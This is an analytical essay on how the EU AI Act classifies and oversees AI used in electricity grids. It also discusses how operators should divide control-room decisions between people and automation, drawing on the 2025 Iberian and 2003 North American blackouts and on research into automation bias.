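A machine-learning tool that monitors measurements from a power line and alerts the control-room operator when a pattern suggests she should shut the line down is very probably high-risk. Its purpose is to prevent damage or injury, and it closely matches the Commission's high-risk example. The Article 6(3) exception would not help, because the Commission doesn't regard a specific recommendation about a case as merely preparatory. The classification would be less certain if relays disconnected the line anyway, since under the draft a backup system that could prevent the harm is relevant.

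Now suppose the company uses AI to find the cheapest settings for its generators and lines, while independent safety relays disconnect anything that exceeds its limits. The Act excludes performance optimisation, so this optimiser could be high-risk only because of what happens when it fails. If the relays catch every dangerous error, it is probably not high-risk. But the relays have to be independent of the optimiser. If they took their settings from the same software, one mistake could make both fail. Relays also protect equipment by cutting off customers, so an error might cause a blackout without damaging any hardware. The classification is then doubtful, because the Commission's draft concentrates on physical harm and gives less weight to lost service, even though a long winter blackout endangers health.

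A day-ahead demand forecast is much easier to classify, and is almost certainly not high-risk as long as it remains a forecast. The Commission names such forecasts as out of scope, their purpose is not protective, and a control-room operator normally has reserves to cover an error. If the company connected the forecast to software that cut off customers automatically, the Commission's rule on combined systems would require assessing the two together.

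The aggregator's charging controller is the hardest of the four to classify. The Commission lists aggregation and demand response among the electricity services that point 2 can cover, so an aggregator can be a critical entity. A small one probably won't be, in which case its controller is not high-risk. For a large aggregator, the classification depends largely on how the provider describes the product. Software sold to earn money from flexible charging serves efficiency and convenience, but software sold to stop a street transformer from overheating seems to have a safety purpose, because the definition includes risks to property.

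The consequences of a failure depend on how many chargers are involved. If a faulty update made 100,000 chargers start drawing 7 kilowatts at once, demand would jump by 700 megawatts. On a 40-gigawatt grid like the one in the opening example, the frequency would begin to fall by about 0.11 hertz per second, and automatic reserves should stop the fall. With a million chargers, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts, and the reserves might not be enough. According to the Florence School of Regulation, stakeholders and researchers often call the definition of a safety component too narrow and fear it will miss uses such as demand-side management. If the controller predicts when each driver will come home, it probably profiles people, and a system that does so cannot use the Article 6(3) exception. But profiling does not bring the controller under point 2 if it was never a safety component.

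### What designers and users must do

Article 14, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They must be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Each of these abilities is required only as far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances.

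Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

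These duties give a control-room operator a legal basis for objecting if her employer buys a high-risk tool that she cannot overrule. They do not limit how much the employer may automate, so a company could let the software run a task without anyone approving its actions, as long as a trained person can watch and intervene. Niet and colleagues criticised this gap in the 2021 proposal, and it remains.

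A safe stop also does not guarantee that the service continues. Article 14 concerns the state of the AI system after someone stops it, and no provision on human oversight requires the company to show that its staff could then keep supplying electricity. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. Article 26 requires competent overseers but leaves companies free to organise their own staff and resources. A company might comply by appointing someone who knows the software's interface thoroughly but has never run the network without it.

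Staff who work with a demand forecast or an optimiser outside the high-risk category have even less to rely on. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly, but the Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. Now they must support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

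Articles 14 and 26 do little for a driver whose charger is controlled by an aggregator, even if the controller is high-risk. The aggregator assigns oversight to its own staff, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. The law could therefore require a stop button in the aggregator's office but not in the driver's app. The Act doesn't provide compensation either. The Florence School of Regulation notes that the EU's amended product-liability rules now cover software, but that national law governs harm those rules don't cover, such as damage to the electricity network from an AI malfunction.

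### Where the Act exempts critical infrastructure

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces still exempts the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, including those used in electricity supply, even when the company using them provides a public service. In 2026 the EU changed only the paperwork, allowing companies to reuse parts of a data-protection assessment and providing for a simplified questionnaire.

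Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It too excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, and the Omnibus did not amend it. If software repeatedly chose the same household for planned power cuts, the household could not use Article 86 to find out why. It might still have a right to know that AI was involved, because Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems under Annex III to inform people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them, with no exception for infrastructure. It is unclear whether cutting off a whole neighbourhood counts as such a decision.

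Article 49 requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database that is largely open to the public. Critical infrastructure systems, listed in point 2, go into national registers instead, which the Act does not require to be public. But a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exception must still register its system in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, Article 49 would let the public look up a grid tool that had escaped the high-risk category but not one that was in it. In 2026 the European Union kept the duty to register systems under the exception and left Article 49 unchanged, but reduced the information that providers must supply.

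The three articles do not state reasons for these exceptions. The exception for registration is probably meant to protect security, since a public list of the software that protects a grid would help attackers. The European Commission notes in another context that infrastructure companies already limit what they disclose to outsiders. The drafters probably made the exceptions in Articles 27 and 86 because they saw infrastructure AI as a danger to physical safety rather than as something that makes decisions about individuals. That view makes more sense for a water-pressure sensor, whose failure would affect everyone on the pipe, than for software that decides whose supply to cut or whose car waits. Security is also a weak reason for these two exceptions, because a company could give its regulator a confidential assessment and could explain one household's power cut without publishing a map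 of the network.

Public institutions have some access even where residents have none. National authorities supervise point 2 systems, even when a developer builds one on its own general-purpose model and the EU's AI Office would otherwise oversee it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain documents about a system through the national authority when their work requires it.

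### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. Until then, the Act does not require any control room to provide human oversight of its AI.

Many systems will stay exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that this exemption also covers further units of the same model sold later. Companies often keep grid equipment for decades, so a tool introduced in November 2027 could stay outside the Act for most of its working life. Retraining the system might end the exemption, but the amended text doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August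 2030 in any case. It is not obvious whether a publicly owned network company is a public authority for this purpose.

Technical standards are also late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on human oversight, logging and transparency. EU legislators cited delayed standards as a reason for the postponement in July 2026, but set no date for this one. The European Commission has also listed guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and on the obligations of providers and deployers, as still in preparation. Without a standard or guidelines, companies have only Article 14's general wording, which does not specify how quickly a stop must take effect or how many automated processes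 one person can realistically watch.

### Should a general law go further?

A defender of the Act can reply that such details don't belong in it, because the same law covers job applications, exam marking and border control. A limit on automation that suited a border guard could disable a power grid's automatic protection. Engineers and regulators in each sector know better which decisions can wait for a person. The European Union followed similar reasoning in the Omnibus, which moved most of the AI requirements for machines into the separate law on machinery.

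This is a good argument against a single ceiling on automation but a less convincing defence of the exceptions for infrastructure. A duty to consider who might lose supply, or to explain a power cut, requires no engineering detail, and the Act already imposes both kinds of duty in other sectors.

Leaving the details to sector rules also works only if somebody writes those rules. For machinery, the EU ordered the Commission to put corresponding AI requirements into the sector's rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus contains no such order for grid software that falls outside the high-risk category. A company that relies on sector rules therefore has to check that they fill the gaps in the table below.

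| Kind of control | What the Act protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator discretion | For high-risk systems, the ability to disregard, reverse or stop the software | How much a company may automate; override of most forecasts and optimisers, and of software that is not AI |
| Operators' competence | Trained overseers with authority for high-risk systems; measures to support AI literacy for all AI systems | Whether staff keep practising the work without the software |
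| Manual fallback | A high-risk system that can halt in a safe state | Whether the service can continue after the halt |
| User choice | Notice when a high-risk system helps make decisions about a person | A household's own override; an explanation of the decision; a practical way to leave an aggregator |
| Public control | National supervision and registration of high-risk systems; access to documents for rights authorities | Public registration; assessment of effects on fundamental rights; a community's power to change the software's priorities |

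## Deciding which decisions to automate

The AI Act doesn't limit how much a company may automate, so each company has to set its own limits. It has to consider each decision in a control room separately, because some take a tenth of a second and others take an afternoon.

### Stages, levels and modes

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can decide how far to automate each one separately. ERCOT's battery forecast, for example, automates most of the analysis but none of the action.

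The paper also has a ten-level scale for automating decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores people.

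The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 means that when nobody answers, the software acts instead of waiting. When a storm sets off more alarms than the control-room operator can read, a level 6 system may in effect be running by itself.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four modes of human oversight and match them to tasks in critical infrastructure. Three resemble the positions in, on and out of the loop that Danaher borrowed from the debate about drones:

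- **Human out of the loop.** Sharma and Pursiainen let software act alone, within preset safety limits, in routine operation and in physical stabilisation that is too fast for people.
- **Human on the loop.** They suggest supervised software for steady operation and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance.
- **Human in the loop.** They want a person to approve decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure.
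- **Human in command.** People set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for passing a decision upwards. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for crises, when someone has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs.

They expect a company to run several modes at once and switch between them. But human in command seems different in kind from the other three. Even a relay that nobody supervises works within limits that somebody chose, so people should be in command of every automated action, not only in a crisis.

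### Four questions for each decision

A company can allocate most decisions by answering four questions.

1. **How much time is there?** Take the time until damage or disconnection, then subtract what the sensors and equipment need. If a person can't understand the problem and approve an action in the time left, automate the action and let people decide its settings beforehand.
2. **What would a mistake cost, and could anyone undo it?** Software can make small, reversible choices while a person watches. A person should approve severe or irreversible ones if time allows. Failing to act can also be a mistake, so compare the cost of waiting with the cost of acting wrongly.
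3. **Is the situation new?** Compare it with the conditions that the engineers designed and tested for. Outside those conditions, the software should hand over to a person if there is time, and otherwise do something simple that people chose in advance.
4. **Does the choice favour some people over others?** If so, someone with the authority to set priorities, such as a regulator, should set them. The software may then apply them at any speed.

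The answers can conflict. Cutting off customers to save the grid is severe and involves a trade-off between people, so it would normally need human approval, but there may be only seconds to do it. In that case the system has to act automatically, and the severity and the trade-off determine how carefully people must choose its settings beforehand. Workload matters too, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out. A person who can check one recommendation in two minutes can't check thirty in ten minutes.

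| Decision | Time available | Cost of a mistake | Trade-off between people | Sensible allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a sudden fall in frequency | Seconds | A blackout, or a needless power cut | Yes, if customers lose supply | Automatic, with thresholds and order set beforehand |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Minutes | Damage or a wider failure | Sometimes | Human approval if it fits, otherwise a prepared automatic action |
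| Hold extra reserve for tomorrow | Hours | Mostly money, but lost supply in extreme weather | Little | Software forecasts, a person decides |
| Pause a car charger | Minutes to hours | Small, unless the driver needs the car | Yes, when capacity is short | Automatic, and the driver can overrule it |
| Set the order of planned power cuts | Weeks or more | Grave for some customers | Yes | A public authority decides, software applies the order |
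| Restart the grid after a blackout | Hours | A failed attempt and a longer blackout | Yes | People decide each stage, with advice from software |

### Two illustrations

**Illustration 1: a lost power station.** Suppose a grid with 30 gigawatts of spinning machines at 50 hertz loses 1 gigawatt of generation, and the machines' stored energy could supply their full output for 3 seconds. By the formula for the initial fall in frequency,

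$$\frac{1 \times 50}{2 \times 3 \times 30} \approx 0.28 \text{ hertz per second.}$$

If nothing responded and the frequency kept falling at the same rate, it would drop by 1 hertz in about 3.6 seconds. An operator could barely read the alarm in that time, let alone find the cause and approve a response, so requiring her approval would effectively prevent a timely response.

**Illustration 2: an overloaded line.** A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags, but this takes time, so engineers may allow an overload for a limited period. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes. Human approval fits if

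$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{approve}} + t_{\text{respond}} \leq 20 \text{ minutes.}$$

If detecting a fault takes 1 minute, diagnosing it 5, approving a response 3 and changing the power station's output 8, the total is 17 minutes. That is fast enough for a person to make the decision. If two faults happen together and diagnosis takes 12 minutes, the total rises to 24, which is too slow. The company could then automate the whole response, or it could buy a battery that responds within 1 minute. The battery brings the total back to 17 minutes, so spending money on equipment can let an operator keep making the decision.

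The time limit can also change while people are working. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic. Grids are designed to survive the loss of one line, but a couple of minutes later generation fell unexpectedly and other lines became increasingly overloaded, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies. One overloaded line disconnected, followed by the area's two remaining links to the grid. The isolated area had too little generation to meet its demand and collapsed at once. Automatic disconnection of customers could not prevent this. An operator who had calculated her time limit after the first fault would have had the wrong deadline, so the company needs to recalculate the limit whenever the grid changes.

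### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is the hardest case for anyone who wants to limit automation. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, affecting more than 50 million people, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but people had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

An expert panel of 49 members investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel included grid companies and regulators, and its leaders came from two companies that the blackout did not affect. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, also had an expert on the panel.

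This failure involved voltage, whereas the first illustration involved a fall in frequency. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy to customers. Equipment that produces reactive power, such as a lightly loaded high-voltage line, raises the voltage nearby. Shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid, and other equipment that absorbs reactive power lower it.

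In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated during two separate periods. The operators cut exports and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations.

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts within 48 seconds. Many of them ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that this cut alone would have reduced the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 megavars if the plants ran at a typical setting. At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected 355 megawatts of generation near Granada, which had been absorbing another 165 megavars.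 The voltage rose further and other plants disconnected, removing more absorption. By 12:33:19, only 22 seconds after the Granada trip, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

Published measurements give a rough idea of how fast the voltage rose. The 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the first plants disconnected. About 19 seconds later another site measured 435.4 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, although the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. Because the sites differ, the two figures don't give an exact rate of rise. According to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European rules for classifying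 incidents count an overvoltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

Spain's operators manually switched both capacitors, which produce reactive power, and shunt reactors. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. In that time, only equipment that continuously adjusts itself to the voltage, such as suitably controlled generators, could have helped.

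The operators might have connected more reactors earlier, or called up more plants that could control voltage. But pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) notes that they couldn't see in real time how far generators were falling short of the reactive power the system needed. The panel's leaders also said that earlier analyses had given no grounds to conclude that the system could fail, according to Swissinfo's *Expertos europeos recomiendan medidas de control de voltaje*.

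The Spanish companies still disagree about the hours before the blackout. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of the large utilities' association says that Red Eléctrica ignored earlier warnings about voltage and ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning machines). Red Eléctrica denies that it failed. The association's members own power stations that the panel also criticised, so neither side is neutral. But if the utilities are right, people had hours to make the most important decision.

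### Would more automation have prevented it?

Switching the reactors faster might not have been enough. Red Eléctrica argues in *Red Electrica presents report incident 28 April and proposes recommendations* (2025) that reactors and capacitors are static equipment that can't make up for generators that fail to control voltage dynamically. The company has an interest in blaming the generators, but the panel's finding about the final 38 seconds supports its technical point. According to POWER, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, drawing on the final report, confirms that the inertia of more spinning machines would not alone have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

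Automation also helped to cause the collapse. Automatic protection disconnected the plants, and some owners had set it to act at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. The fixed power factor was also an automatic rule, and a bad one for that day. When the frequency fell, the emergency systems disconnected customers and pumps as their designers intended. But the designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, and shedding load can push the voltage up.

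The blackout therefore shows that a general limit on automation would be dangerous if it covered voltage control. It does not support automating everything else, because the operators lacked good information as well as fast controls, and badly chosen automatic settings made things worse. The missing controls were not new. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that voltage control was not high technology and that the industry had long known how to do it.

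The panel made 22 recommendations. It wants generators to respond actively to voltage, grid companies to keep larger reserves of reactive power, and their operators to see those reserves in real time. It also recommends a review of protection settings, a common operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, and defence plans that can cope with fast changes in voltage. It was more cautious about switching shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel asked for detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach, rather than telling companies to automate the switches.

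Albustami and Taha propose a way to give people more time to act. Their software tests how the grid, in its current state, would respond to possible next events, such as a lost plant or a disconnected reactor. For each event, it calculates whether the voltage would trigger protective relays to disconnect other plants, and looks for the cheapest fast response that would prevent this. In the developers' own simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the software flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the period it examined. If the method also worked in a real control room, an operator could learn at 12:25 that the grid was fragile and act before 12:33, when she could no longer do anything.

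### What happens when nobody has seen the problem before

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that full automation remains inadequate in a crisis, however good the technology becomes. Developers train AI to handle variation that they can represent statistically, but a crisis may involve a chain of failures that nobody modelled. A system may then fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They concede that people also do badly, because stress and too much information narrow their attention, but they think people are better than AI at reinterpreting a situation and making moral judgements.

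The paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, but its claim about machines is plausible. The grid model GENCO already has trouble with unfamiliar networks, and a controller trained on European records from before 2025 would have had no example of an overvoltage cascade like the Iberian one. Developers could add simulated crises to the training data, but this would help only with the kinds of crisis they had thought to simulate.

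The Iberian defence plans, which used preset rules, suggest that the problem is wider than machine learning. They failed because their designers had not prepared for that kind of emergency. People have an advantage in new situations only if they have time to think, and the operators, who had never seen such an emergency either, could not use their judgement in the last 22 seconds.

Engineers had time to make decisions that afternoon, since restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. They tried to restart several Spanish regions from local power stations, and when some attempts failed, they brought in power from neighbouring zones. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave this sort of decision to people.

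For emergencies that are both fast and new, simple automatic control is probably safer than a sophisticated model. A generator that absorbs more reactive power whenever the voltage rises can respond even if no one foresaw the cause. Such a control can still reach its limits or interact badly with other controls, which is why the panel also wanted larger reserves.

### Deciding in advance

People govern a fast automated action by choosing its settings in advance. For the relays that disconnect customers in an emergency, they must decide at what frequency to start, how much demand to cut at each step, and in what order customers lose supply. Suppose a country cuts 5% of demand at 49 hertz and another 5% for every further drop of 0.2 hertz. Engineers can calculate whether those steps would stop a given fall in frequency, but not whether a dialysis clinic should lose power before a water-pumping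 station, or whether the same suburb should always be cut off first. A public authority should decide this order after hearing from the people affected, and record its reasons so that a later authority can change the order.

People also decide how much time the automatic systems have to respond. In the first illustration, if the spinning machines' stored energy lasted 2 seconds instead of 3, the frequency would fall by 1 hertz in 2.4 seconds instead of 3.6. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator proposed lowering the minimum inertia it keeps on the grid. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, an independent review published by the energy regulator, found the general approach to risk sound but noted that the analysis lacked detailed validation and used a simplified model of frequency. Industry's response was mixed, and some concerns were unresolved. Experts and companies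 could debate these limits in advance, which they can't do while a power station is failing.

Settings that people chose years ago can become wrong. A relay may disconnect a neighbourhood that used to draw power from the grid but now supplies it on sunny afternoons from rooftop solar panels. Disconnecting it at those times makes a shortage worse. The Iberian panel recommended adaptive load shedding, which would presumably use current conditions to choose what to disconnect. That would work better than a fixed list, but it would be harder for a regulator to know in advance the order in which areas would lose power. The regulator could keep control by setting conditions that the software must always meet, such as exempting hospitals and not cutting off any district twice while others have had no cuts. It could then test the software on data from past days before allowing it to operate.

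### Two technical documents and a bright line

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two documents that give engineers more detailed guidance. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in functions that affect safety. One of its approaches is to surround equipment controlled by AI with safety functions that don't use AI, like the independent relays that would stop a faulty optimiser from overloading a line. ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with whether people can control an AI system, including whether they can observe its state, how control passes between it and a person, how it reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more automation is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time, and if they keep authority over the most serious decisions.

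*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of control-system suppliers, proposes a simpler test. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the briefing but states that it is not the society's official position. The suppliers distinguish generative AI, such as language models, from other machine learning, and rank applications by how bad a failure would be. In the most critical systems, generative AI may advise but not act, and a person called the "command broker" must make the decision. Other machine learning may act by itself even there, provided that engineers can test it thoroughly. The suppliers draw their "bright line" between the high and medium ranks, but their table also requires a command broker for generative AI at the medium rank. Generative AI may therefore act alone only in the least critical systems, and only to a limited extent.

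The suppliers' reason is that generative AI can give different answers to the same input, while other machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Deterministic programs are easier to test, but they can still make the same forecasting error every time or fail in conditions that their engineers never tested. The suppliers also note that machine-learning programs may adjust themselves with use, so an old test may be a poor guide to how a program behaves now.

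In an invented example from the briefing, Jim, who manages flexible devices for a distribution company, raises the limit for a car-charging station because of a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the chargers overload the local line and the neighbourhood loses power. Jim made the final decision, so having a human command broker did not prevent the failure. The bright line would also have allowed the software to raise the limit without him, because the forecast was not generative.

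The suppliers' remedy is to check such decisions against live grid measurements, which is close to the approach of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Engineers used a similar method in some very high-risk systems. When they couldn't prove that complicated control software was safe, they enclosed it in a simple logic device that they could test completely. A company could use the bright line to keep language models away from its most critical switches, and still require an independent check on any software that acts, whatever technique it uses. For the charging station, that check could be a device that measures the current on the line and reduces charging before the line disconnects.

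## Keeping control-room operators able to judge the machine

Jim, the manager in the suppliers' invented example, had the final say and approved a bad forecast anyway. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why real operators are likely to do the same. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms. She wrote that designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

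Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. A company gives a decision to a computer because the computer is faster and can weigh more factors, so an operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. She can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard she should use. Taking over is harder still. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation but has had less practice.

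*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, concludes that a company can't save money by hiring unskilled people to watch the automation, because they wouldn't know what to look for. Machine learning probably makes this worse, because there may be no written rules for an engineer to read afterwards.

### Losing track of the grid

According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator thinks in predictions and plans, such as which line will fill up next and what she will do about it, rather than in raw readings. These take time to form, so operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare.

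Psychologists call this being "out of the loop". An operator can be out of the loop in this sense, unlike in Danaher's, while having every legal power to intervene.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the idea with a navigation task. Volunteers made driving decisions with an expert system that did none of the work, all of it, or something in between. Then the expert system failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well, and those with poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. The full-automation group had seen much the same information as everyone else, so Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. The volunteers weren't grid operators, and the task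 was very different from control-room work. But the study suggests keeping operators involved in part of the reasoning even when the software could do it all.

Asking operators to pay closer attention doesn't work. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Machines therefore have to do the routine watching and sound an alarm, and something has to check that the alarms work. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting a drifting voltage can hide the drift until it can't correct any further, so it should also report when it is making unusually large corrections.

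### The failed alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force traced its beginning to Ohio, where alarm software at the power company FirstEnergy had stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators' screens stayed on but showed no new alarms, and the operators got no warning that the alarm software had failed.

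Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and the control room received no alarm for any of them. A neighbouring company had phoned at 14:32 about an earlier, brief disconnection, but the FirstEnergy operators had no alarm for that either and gave the call little weight. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted them, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms had come back. An engineer at MISO, which was responsible for overseeing the wider area, had switched off the automatic trigger for the program that estimates the state of the grid to fix a fault, and had forgotten to switch it on again.

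The uncontrollable part of the blackout began just before 16:06 and lasted only a few minutes. The task force found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the blackout. After the first of the three lines failed, the operators had roughly an hour to act and the authority to do so, but they didn't know they needed to.

The alarm software wasn't AI, and there is no sign that the operators had lost their skills by depending on it. But they trusted the absence of alarms over a phone call from people who could see the problem. A fairly cheap remedy is a regular test signal, with a separate alarm that sounds when the signal stops. A rule should also require IT staff to tell the control room about any fault in its tools. These precautions matter at least as much for a language model that ranks alarms, such as EPRI's aLLarMa, because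 a ranking that omits the critical alarm looks the same to operators as one from a day without any critical alarms.

### How approval becomes a habit

Automation bias also occurs when the software is running normally. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The group without the aid did better at monitoring.

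Habit makes this worse over time. Suppose a program makes 40 recommendations an hour, and 999 in 1,000 are sound. An operator sees 320 in an eight-hour shift, so she gets a bad one about once every three shifts. All her other checks confirm that the software was right. If she stops checking, her work will be faster and no worse for days, which may well please her manager.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, warned in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that an operator's approval can turn into a reflex. It set out different modes of operation for AI, advised training and limits on inputs, and said the operator should have the final input. The white paper is only advisory, unlike NERC's standards.

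The warning is in slight tension with the view about final input, because every decision that waits for an operator's approval is another chance to form the habit. Final input is probably more meaningful if a company reserves it for decisions that deserve several minutes of thought and lets people set limits in advance for the rest. Limits on inputs could also help if they stop a program from giving confident advice about readings unlike any in its training data.

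Planting false recommendations to keep operators alert makes more sense in a simulator than in a working control room, because everyone in a simulator knows that the instructor may have tampered with the advice. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to increase the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it.

### What experiments with automated advice have found

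*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), the best-known attempt to combine the evidence, pooled 18 experiments. It used the four stages of a task that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had distinguished, and counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. According to Johnson's (2025) summary of the results, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it also worsens people's situational awareness and their recovery from failures.

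Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. ERCOT's battery forecast would be on the safer side of that boundary. A program that recommends which line to switch would be on the riskier side, even though it too is decision support and leaves the decision to the operator.

How far this applies to a real control room is disputed. Replying to a critic who had raised the inconsistent results of individual experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning express reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour can't be deduced in this way. The worry is reasonable because operators work with colleagues, telephones and several programs at once, which may either catch a mistake or add to the confusion.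 The pooled results give a company reason to test a tool in its own simulator, but are less useful for predicting what the test will find.

Research on driving is even less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' awareness deteriorated when they turned to other tasks. If the same is true in control rooms, operators' awareness depends heavily on what they do with the attention that software frees, and a manager who fills that time with extra paperwork would remove most of the benefit.

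One study did test AI advice in a realistic grid control room, but with only one participant. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) used PNNL's replica of a utility control room. The laboratory had also developed the tool under test, ACAT, which uses a neural network to recommend how to keep the grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. ACAT was an early prototype that worked on only one model network, with 118 nodes.

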